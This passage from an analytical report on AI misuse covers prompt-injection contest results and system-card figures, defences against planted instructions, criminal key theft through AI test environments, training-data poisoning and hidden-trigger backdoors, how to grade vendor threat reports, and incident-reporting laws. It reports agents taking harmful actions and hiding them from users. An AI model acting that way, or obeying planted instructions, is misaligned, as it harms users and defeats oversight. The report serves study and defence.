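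CAISI also tried five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 percent on one try and 80 percent after 25 tries. Success rates varied widely by task, and the file theft, by far the most harmful, succeeded less often than most.

A public contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) drew almost 2,000 people, who attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Attacks hidden in outside material worked far more often than attacks typed directly by the user, averaging 27.1 percent against 5.7 percent. These averages can't be shares of all attempts, since only about 3.4 percent of all attempts succeeded. When the organisers reran a selection of the attacks, ten tries were enough to break most models nearly every time.

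In the most informative contest on planted instructions, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2 percent (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and also hid it in roughly half of those, so user complaints would reveal only part of the problem.

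The contestants had an easier task than real attackers, because they could see the whole conversation and knew which action the agent had to take. But most of the models ran without extended reasoning, which seemed to make at least one of them, Kimi K2, more resistant.

Dziemian and colleagues then took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on others. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, 44 to 81 percent of the time, while attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. One contestant's template worked with tiny changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One skilled attacker and many people copying the text might therefore be enough to cause a sudden wave of hijackings. Weaker models would be hit hardest, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that DeepSeek's models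 remained easier to hijack than the leading American ones.

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. The figures below come from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Those for earlier results come from coverage by VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest with 464 participants.

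| Model | Test | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | Not given | 27.0% in 15 |
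| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | Not given | 8.5% in 15 |

Extrapolating from the success rate of a single try overstates the danger of repeated attacks. If every try had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Opus 4.5, a *p* of 4.7 percent would give 38 percent after ten tries and 99 percent after a hundred. The measured figures are 33.6 and 63 percent, probably because attacks succeed almost at once in some scenarios and keep failing in others, so each further try adds less.

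Scores from different tests in the table can't be used to rank models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0 percent on one set of attacks and 27.0 percent on the other, so Astra's 8.5 percent and Opus 5's 2.0 percent are not directly comparable. Opus 4.5 failed ten times as often against Gray Swan's very strong attacks as in the contest, which counted every attempt, including clumsy ones. Comparisons within one test are much more reliable, and they suggest that both companies' newest models are harder to hijack than their predecessors.

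Those attacks came from earlier contests, but CAISI's experience suggests that new ones would succeed more often. Anthropic also used an automated attacker that improves with practice. In programming tasks without added safeguards, 0.56 percent of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but it made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 13 of them. The attacker had practised on older models, so one trained directly against Opus 5 might succeed more often.

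More capable models are not reliably safer. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, professional testers successfully attacked Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 scenarios and the smaller Sonnet 5 in 9.

### Defences and what they cost

Developers train their models on large numbers of attacks. OpenAI generates its attacks with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that planted instructions succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, they succeeded 0.21 percent of the time. But OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of attacker, so Gray Swan's outside test is better evidence of progress.

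Another approach is to label outside material so that the model can recognise it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions Microsoft's version, called spotlighting. Labelling takes little effort, but it works only if the model acts on the labels.

Filters work outside the model. Anthropic's probes inspect web pages and other tool results before the model acts on them. In some products, auto mode adds a second filter that can stop the software from carrying out dangerous actions. With auto mode on, no browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, though that result is statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2 percent of similar scenarios.

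Some filters stop far more attacks than others. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that attacks on Opus 4.5 in a browser succeeded 8.0 percent of the time with no filters, 7.6 percent with its old filters and 1.4 percent with improved ones. "Safeguards enabled" therefore means little unless the developer says which safeguards. Filters can also raise false alarms, which attack rates don't measure. If a filter wrongly stops one harmless page in a thousand, an agent that reads a thousand pages a day will lose about one legitimate page a day.

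In the school example, the first filter might detect the hidden line. The second would probably let the email through, because sending the head teacher a recommendation is what the secretary asked for.

Microsoft's FIDES takes a stricter approach called information-flow control. It tracks where information came from and applies fixed rules to what an agent may do with it. A rule could forbid the agent to send any email that depends on an outside web page. Planted instructions cannot change that rule, but it would also stop the agent from emailing a legitimate comparison of coach companies based on outside web pages. Defences that offer the firmest guarantees tend to make the agent less useful.

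Developers can also make the agent ask a person for approval before it does anything important. This works for rare actions such as payments, but someone who has to approve fifty steps a day will soon stop reading them. Checking the agent's logs afterwards instead is also hard, because they are long and complicated.

Claims about new defences need outside testing too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest in which people attacked ten models and five defences for prize money. Dziemian and colleagues cite it as evidence that adaptive attackers can easily get past defences whose reported attack success rate was zero. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The 2026 results show such attacks getting harder, but they don't refute OpenAI's view.

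### GTG-50020 and the AI vendors

GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who tried to reach an unreleased Claude model, first attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms. According to Anthropic, the actor took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and wanted $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it, either as a ransom or from buyers on dark-web forums.

The actor then used the same skills against the AI industry, starting with the vendor whose automated test environment disclosed its keys in response to planted instructions. Such environments are attractive targets because they have to process unfamiliar material, and companies may guard them less carefully than the services their customers use. The actor's operation automatically switched to the stolen keys and kept attacking the vendor and several unrelated targets at the vendor's expense.

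The four-day campaign against roughly thirty AI companies ran from the same infrastructure and reached a new company about every three hours. Much of the work was automated. In one of the actor's workflows, a person wrote a file defining the scope of the attack on a target, then several AI agents searched for weaknesses in parallel. The workflow tested whether each apparent success gave real access, added the result to a report and moved on to the next target.

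The actor's stated goal was the unreleased Claude model, but Anthropic says every attempt failed and its own systems were never compromised. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion and is the only party that can fully check it. It does not say how many of the thirty companies lost anything, so the case record should keep listing the later campaign as an "attempt" until a victim or investigator reports more.

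Besides GTG-50020, Anthropic saw several actors use prompt injection to steal keys from services built on LiteLLM, software that lets an application send requests to many developers' models through one interface. An attacker who steals from one of these services may get keys to several models at once. That can be worth more to a thief than hijacking an ordinary user's agent, which may explain why the clearest criminal cases involve companies' systems.

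### Compromised software packages

Attackers can also tamper with AI software before a company installs it. Programmers build applications from ready-made packages, which often depend on other packages, and malicious code in any of them will run on the machines of everyone who installs the altered version. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that TeamPCP, a group also known as UNC6780, had begun breaking into companies through AI software and the packages it depends on. The attackers then tried to move into the victims' wider networks, and their activities included ransomware and extortion.

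In a case like this, the model doesn't have to misread anything. If the altered code only steals keys, the attack is ordinary theft, and misuse begins when someone uses the keys to run a model for harmful purposes. It counts as hijacking only if the code also changes what a model or agent does. The record should name the method as well as the product, since an "attack on LiteLLM" could mean planted instructions in a running service or malicious code in the package. Planted instructions affect one service at a time, while malicious code in the package could affect everyone who installs it.

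### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to give a model a behaviour its developer did not intend. Often the attacker wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Normal tests won't contain the trigger, so the model passes them.

A 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others found that an attacker could tamper with a model using 250 documents in its training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data. If that share were 0.1 percent, a model trained on 260 billion tokens would require roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the study.

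Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models learned from proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise, because this effect is harmless and easy to measure.

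The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught an existing model to switch from English to German. They found it again in fine-tuning, the later stage of training, when they made two models comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples used in fine-tuning still determined the outcome when the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

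The largest model in the study was far smaller than today's leading ones, and writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, so the results don't show that 250 web pages can corrupt the next frontier model. Nor do they show how many documents it would take to make an agent quietly sabotage a certain kind of work. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive the post-training that a commercial model goes through. Extra training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and earlier studies found conflicting results on whether backdoors survive.

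A real attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's data filters, while the researchers put them straight into the training set. This may not be a big obstacle. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27 percent of one well-known public training set. That is well over a thousand times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter model. An insider with access to training could add the documents directly, without planting them on the web.

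### Concealed loyalties and text written for models

A trigger can also be a topic, a name or a date. A model with a hidden loyalty would work normally until its answer affected a certain person, company or state, and would then secretly favour that party. A model that openly refuses to criticise its home government is different, because users can see the refusal and allow for it.

In the closest experiment that Souly and colleagues mention, from 2023, as few as 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples made a language model treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative. An attacker could use the same effect to make a model speak badly of a politician. But making an agent pursue a government's interests over many steps, and hide that it is doing so, would probably require far more control over training. A developer's own leadership or staff are therefore more plausible culprits than someone who posts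 documents on the web.

States may also try to influence models by publishing a lot of text. The most commonly suspected example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that republish propaganda in many languages and seem to attract few human readers. The articles may be intended for AI models, but a contractor paid per article or an attempt to raise search rankings could produce the same pattern, so the intent is hard to prove from the websites alone.

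Such text can reach a chatbot's answers in two ways. A developer may collect it for training, in which case it takes months to have any effect, or the chatbot may find it through a web search while answering a question. Asking the same question with web search turned off helps tell these apart. If the false claim disappears, it probably came from the search, and the model itself is unaffected. A tracker should record data poisoning only when there is evidence that the text affected training. It should list cases where a chatbot repeats a false article it found online under influence operations.

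### How each attack would come to light

| Attack | Best public evidence | What would probably reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions that extract keys | Criminal cases | Unexpected charges on a key, or a provider's investigation of the thief |
| Planted instructions aimed at ordinary users' agents | Contests, and researchers' attacks on products in use | The agent's log, if somebody reads it |
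| Altered software packages | Criminal cases | A comparison with the original code, or strange network traffic |
| Hidden triggers | Laboratory models | Luck, or a search of the training data |
| Concealed loyalty | Laboratory experiments with simple biases | Pairs of questions that differ only in a name, or a tip from an insider |
| Text seeded on the web for models | Suspected campaigns | Chatbots that keep citing the same obscure sites |

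Hidden triggers would be especially hard to find by trial and error. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take about four years. Souly and colleagues found that phrases very similar to the trigger usually had no effect, so near misses would rarely help narrow the search.

A developer who finds a trigger can search the training data for it and may find the web pages it came from. The pages might show when someone planted the text, but probably not who did it, so the actor class would start as "unknown". The search could also fail, because researchers have designed poisoned data that teaches a model a response that appears nowhere in the data.

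## Reading a threat report and grading a case

A developer that finds poisoned documents in its training data may choose not to disclose them. Outsiders know about most of the cases described so far because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Microsoft chose to publish them. To compare them, a tracker has to convert the four companies' different publications into a common format.

### What the companies publish

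| Company | Main reports | Period covered | Evidence shown | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March, August and November 2025, September 2026 | Stated: December 2025 to August 2026 in the latest | Attackers' workflows; network addresses for several cases | Requests, answers and accounts on Claude |
| OpenAI | February, June and October in both 2025 and 2026 | Usually no fixed period | Screenshots of posts; operators' own work reports | Use of ChatGPT, and public posts that match it |
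| Google | January and November 2025; February, May, September and November 2026 | Roughly the time since the previous report | Malware; servers that attackers left exposed | Use of Gemini, break-ins that Mandiant investigates, crime forums |
| Microsoft | A yearly Digital Defense Report, and posts on single groups or tools | About a year for the yearly report | Counts of sign-in attempts and targeted customers | Attacks on its business customers |

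Google's reports cover both attackers' requests and break-ins at their victims, as Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) explains. Even so, its analysts wrote in September 2026 that they had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic published the case of GTG-50020's unsupervised agents that same month. When a company says it has "not observed" something, or calls a case a "first", it is describing only what it has seen itself.

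The companies also differ in how specifically they identify actors. In February, Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private companies "all over the world" to extract its models' abilities, while Anthropic named three Chinese developers. A record based on Google's statement can only list the actor as an unknown company.

xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot don't seem to publish regular reports on the misuse of their own models. Meta has published threat reports for years, but mostly about fake accounts on its social networks. A ranking of models by published cases would therefore put Claude and ChatGPT near the top simply because their developers write the most. The FBI found that attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models, and nobody should expect those models' developers to describe the attacks.

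### What the reports miss

If an actor runs an open-weight model privately, no developer sees the requests. In June, OpenAI could not say why two Chinese influence operations had used ChatGPT, even though Chinese operators' strategy favours locally run Chinese models. The operations that OpenAI catches may therefore be a small and unrepresentative share of those that use AI.

Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't keep their conversations. Automatic filters can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators can't review the conversations later. Anthropic now requires 30 days of retention for queries to its Fable model, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). That should help investigators find cases they would previously have missed.

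Actors also split their work among models. Help Net Security reports that one Chinese espionage group used a tool for switching between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex to write exploits and phishing messages. Each developer might see only part of that operation and grade it as minor. If all three publish it, a careless tracker would count it three times.

Anthropic picks cases partly for their novelty, so a technique may disappear from its reports once it becomes routine. Someone tracking the reports could then think the technique is declining when it is spreading.

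Publishers also have interests. On the day Google released its November findings, it used them to promote its own security product in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026). OpenAI's June report was about covert criticism of AI data centres and false claims that ChatGPT had leaked user data. OpenAI wrote that the campaign against it "should raise concerns", even though the campaign was graded Category One. The accounts spreading the false claims didn't appear to have posted any text written by ChatGPT, so OpenAI linked them to the banned users by looking at how accounts on X reposted each other.

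A tracker should take the observations and the grade from such a report and leave out the adjectives.

### More cases, or more investigators?

The number of published cases depends on how many cases occur, what share of them the companies detect, and what share of those they publish. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each of two years, and the companies publish half of what they detect. If they detect 5 percent in the first year and 8 percent in the second, the published total rises 60 percent, from 25 to 40, even though the number of actual cases has not changed.

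The companies have been publishing more often. Ten months passed between Google's reports of January and November 2025, but the gaps since then have been between ten weeks and four months. In August 2026, OpenAI also published separate accounts of a Cambodian scam campaign and a Russian influence operation that used a fake "sovereignty" index. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covered the first, and Paganini (2026) described the second in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

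Totals from different companies can't be added together because the companies count different things. OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks by October 2025, while Anthropic usually reports on groups and sometimes on accounts. Comparing a company's reports with its own earlier ones is much safer, but only if the company still selects cases the same way. Companies could make these comparisons far easier by publishing how many investigators they employ and how many accounts those investigators reviewed.

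### From report to record

1. Find the original report, and note who published it, when, and what period it covers. News articles often leave out qualifications.
2. Separate what the publisher saw, what it inferred, and what it repeats from somebody else, including the attacker.
3. Search the file for the same activity under another name.
4. Fill in the six fields of the case record, and write "unknown" wherever the report gives no answer.
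5. Grade the evidence, then judge attribution, uplift and severity separately.
6. Ask a second person to grade the same report without seeing the first person's answers.

Four grades are enough for the evidence:

- A: two parties with separate data observed the activity.
- B: one party observed it and published traces that others can check.
- C: one party observed it, and outsiders can't check.
- D: the claim comes only from the attacker or an unnamed source.

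Different parts of a case can get different grades. In October 2026, OpenAI described a Russian operation in Latin America whose members claimed to have impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and a Polish news report about it led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

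Public evidence therefore supports the event and the politician's reaction. The claim that the Russians caused the event is less certain. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the same operators also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, its first case at that level, but the rating seems to depend at least partly on believing operators who padded their reports.

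### Attribution

Companies often write "likely" or "high confidence" without defining either. In Intelligence Community Directive 203, the analytic standard for US intelligence agencies, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Confidence is rated separately as "high", "moderate" or "low", and describes how good the evidence behind the judgement is. AI companies may not follow this scale, so the record should keep their exact words instead of converting them into percentages.

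"Consistent with" is usually the weakest of these phrases, because the same evidence can be consistent with several suspects.

Confidence may also vary between parts of an attribution. OpenAI judged that the people behind the data centre campaign were likely in China, likely worked for a private technology company, and likely served provincial government clients. For the second operation in the same report, OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to. The record should therefore have separate entries for location, organisation and client, each with its own confidence level.

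### Uplift

Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. A tracker can treat speed as how much faster the actor worked, scale as how many more targets it handled, and depth as whether it did things it couldn't have done before. Grading each as "none", "some", "large" or "unknown" is precise enough, because published cases almost never include a measurement of how the same actor performed without AI.

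Anthropic's definition of uplift includes both the boost in capability and the extra harm, but one can be large when the other is small. The Russians in Latin America used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors and less often to produce fake material for the public, according to KJZZ. AI presumably saved them a lot of paperwork, but it may have contributed little to the political reaction. The uplift grade should therefore cover only capability, and harm should be graded under severity.

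### Severity

Severity is what happened to the victims, whether or not AI made much difference. A simple scale could look like this:

| Severity | Confirmed loss |
|---|---|
| Low | None |
| Moderate | Up to ten organisations, or the personal data of fewer than 100,000 people |
| High | More than that, or important defence or government secrets |
| Critical | Deaths, or the long failure of a service that people depend on |

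The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, but they have to stay the same from year to year. Unconfirmed losses belong in a note, because otherwise a frightening failed attempt could get a higher grade than a successful theft.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, combined several of these judgements into one number. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from each summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They found 13,873 observed actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics, which are the catalogue's broad categories.

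Each account then got a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the observed or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for impact makes the score zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, because they wanted working malware to count as a risk even if it had no known victim.

However, very different cases can get the same score. If each signal were worth a third of the total, an account with full marks for two signals and nothing for impact would score 67, and so would an account with two-thirds of the marks on all three. The score shows how worried a defender should be about an account, but it doesn't measure damage or predict whether an attack will work.

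Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67 percent used it to help write malware, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk actor, but this may partly result from their scoring method, which gives such techniques the highest risk weight.

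Technical skill and the number of techniques used were poor guides to risk. Their correlations with it were 0.28 and 0.27, so each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. GTG-1002 had a risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while some low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because it used Claude as an orchestrator. ATT&CK has no entries for that kind of behaviour, so the study's catalogue leaves out what its authors consider most dangerous.

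The most striking result is that the share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose 1.7-fold, from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. This is easy to misquote as a 1.7-fold rise in high-risk actors. Guru and colleagues also write that a majority of accounts in the second half had a medium score. Taken literally, this means at most about 6 percent of accounts in that period scored high or critical, and they don't say in their text how much that group grew.

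They acknowledge that some of the rise may also come from better detection. They only included accounts with enough detail to analyse, so a change in how investigators worked could have changed the mix. But the median account used 16 techniques in both halves, so investigators probably weren't just writing longer summaries.

The study is still the best published attempt to look beyond a few striking cases. Its main limits are that it covers only Claude and only accounts that Anthropic caught, and that it studies accounts rather than people. Mishcon de Reya points out that the most capable attackers may avoid Claude because Anthropic monitors it. The law firm is less convincing when it takes an 8.6 percent fall in phishing as a sign that attackers have moved on to more significant uses, since they could also have moved their phishing to a cheaper model.

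### Three cases on one form

The form below combines the case record with the three judgements and adds the degree of AI use. It covers the Russian espionage group GTG-20006, the ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014) and Alibaba's distillation campaign, which Anthropic calls GTG-16005.

| Field | GTG-20006 | GTG-50014 | GTG-16005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of activity | Between December 2025 and August 2026 | Between December 2025 and August 2026 | April to July 2026 |
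| Published | September 2026 | September 2026 | June and September 2026 |
| Actor class | State | Criminal | Company |
| Attribution in Anthropic's words | "Consistent with" Russian state-nexus espionage | "Suspected" affiliates | "High confidence" |
| Attack type | Misuse | Misuse, partly with stolen keys | Copying and theft |
| Target | Governments, diplomats and drone makers | Companies and their customers' data | The reasoning of Claude Opus |
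| Stage reached | Harm | Harm | Access; effect claimed by Anthropic |
| Degree of AI use | Mostly operator | Orchestrator | Not applicable |
| Evidence | B; A for the hotel WiFi method | B | C |
| Uplift: speed | Large | Large | Unknown |
| Uplift: scale | Some | Large | Unknown |
| Uplift: depth | Unknown | Some | Unknown |
| Severity | High | High | Low |

Part of the evidence on GTG-20006 gets an A because Microsoft published its own report in July on the method used against hotel guests. The severity is high because the group stole drone technology and more than 300,000 identity records.

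A strict grader might write "unknown, probably state" instead of "state", since Anthropic gives no confidence level. "State" seems better because of the group's targets and its public link to Midnight Blizzard.

Graders of GTG-50014 could disagree about the number of victims and about whether the affiliates are one case or several. The attackers took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Anthropic says they also "accessed systems" holding tens of millions of passenger records at an airline. One grader might add those passengers to the total, while another would wait for evidence that the attackers copied the records. Severity is high either way, so this disagreement affects the count of people affected but not the grade.

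Graders could disagree most about Alibaba's campaign. The evidence gets a C because Anthropic published no traces that outsiders could use to check the traffic. A grader who believes the NSA, CISA and the FBI used their own data for their joint advisory would give the evidence an A. Severity is low because nobody has shown a measurable loss, but a grader who counts the harvested reasoning itself as Anthropic's loss would rate it moderate. Someone who accepts Anthropic's claim about Qwen would record the stage reached as "effect".

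When graders disagree, the record should show both grades and the reason. Measuring how often they agree also helps, but simple percentages can be misleading. Suppose two graders each call 80 percent of cases "high" and the rest "moderate". They would agree 68 percent of the time even if they assigned those grades at random. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, is (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. If these two graders agree on 80 percent of cases, kappa is about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They probably need clearer definitions before anyone relies on their grades.

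### One group, several names

Each company names groups based on what it can see, so one company's group may be only part of another's, or may overlap with it. The best evidence for merging two entries is shared infrastructure, such as the same server or malware in the same weeks. The same victims on the same dates are also good evidence. Similar methods are much weaker evidence.

Names can be misleading. Midnight Blizzard is a Russian group, while MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE is Google's name for a North Korean group that, according to Hindustan Times, tampered with Claude Code's settings on victims' machines to install a backdoor. CaptiveCrunch is Microsoft's name for the method GTG-20006 used against hotel guests, not for a group, so it belongs in the record as a link to that part of the case.

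A case listed under a new name may also rely on the same source. MITRE lists GTG-1002's operation as campaign C0062 in *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, but cites Anthropic's report for what the attackers did. The two entries describe the same case and should be merged without changing the evidence grade.

OpenAI was rightly cautious about linking one of its June cases to an earlier Chinese operation called "Nine-emdash Line". An X account from the June case had posted images that also appeared on accounts from the earlier operation, but OpenAI decided that this was not enough to connect the two, since anyone can copy an image. A tracker should keep such cases separate and note the resemblance.

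A tracker should record the date, reason and level of confidence for every merge, and keep the original entries in the file. If Anthropic later decides that two of the ShinyHunters affiliates were unrelated, the tracker can then split the case and correct the earlier totals in a few minutes.

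## Who must report incidents, to whom and how fast

Companies choose which cases go into their threat reports. A legal duty to report could cover the cases they leave out, but the American laws written for frontier models mostly apply only after somebody has been hurt, and reports made under them stay confidential. General cybersecurity laws apply sooner, but they cover breached networks and personal data, not models.

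### Laws written for frontier models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. A serious incident means a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The theft of a model's weights doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

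The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists copying model weights among the serious cybersecurity breaches that developers are to report within five days. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved in an infrastructure disruption is enough to trigger a report, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

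Signing the Code is voluntary, and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. For these models, the Act itself only requires reports "without undue delay", so a developer that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, has no fixed number of days in which to report. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributes the two-day and five-day deadlines to the Act, but they come from the Code.

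California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four events:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

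A catastrophic risk involves a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

| | EU | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
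|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Same as California |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
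| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Published | Nothing automatically | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | First anonymised summary by 1 January 2029 |
| Highest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

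All three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three laws effectively reach every major frontier developer in the world, because they apply to any model that users in these states can access.

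Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue can be fined for missing a report, although smaller ones have to report too. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million in the EU and $1 million in California. The American fines are probably too small to make a large developer report an incident it badly wants to keep secret.

The state laws are nearly useless for tracking weight theft because they require companies to report it only if someone dies or is injured. The whistleblower chapter of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also counts weight theft that causes "damage to, or loss of, property", but the reporting chapter omits those words. New York's original bill would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that showed an increased risk of critical harm, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. eWeek's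 *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* adds that such incidents could have included breaches by outside attackers. An amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced that text with the narrower definition (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

Illinois also requires outside audits, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a first among the states. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. So the auditor reviews how a developer plans to identify and handle incidents, and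 how it protects unreleased weights, but doesn't have to check that the developer reported every incident.

No federal statute requires developers to report incidents involving their models. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules. All three state laws would let a developer follow a suitable federal reporting rule instead, if one is adopted.

### General cyber-incident laws

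These laws cover many companies besides AI developers. Under most of them, the company whose systems or data the intruder reached must report the incident. If the model is hosted in the cloud, that company may be the cloud provider.

| Law | Who reports what | Deadline and recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rules | Listed companies, for incidents that matter to investors | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material; Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Yes |
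| CIRCIA, a US law of 2022 | Critical-infrastructure companies, for substantial incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom; CISA | No |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Cloud hosts, data centres and other important services | First warning in 24 hours, notice in 72 hours, final report a month later; national cyber authority | Usually not |
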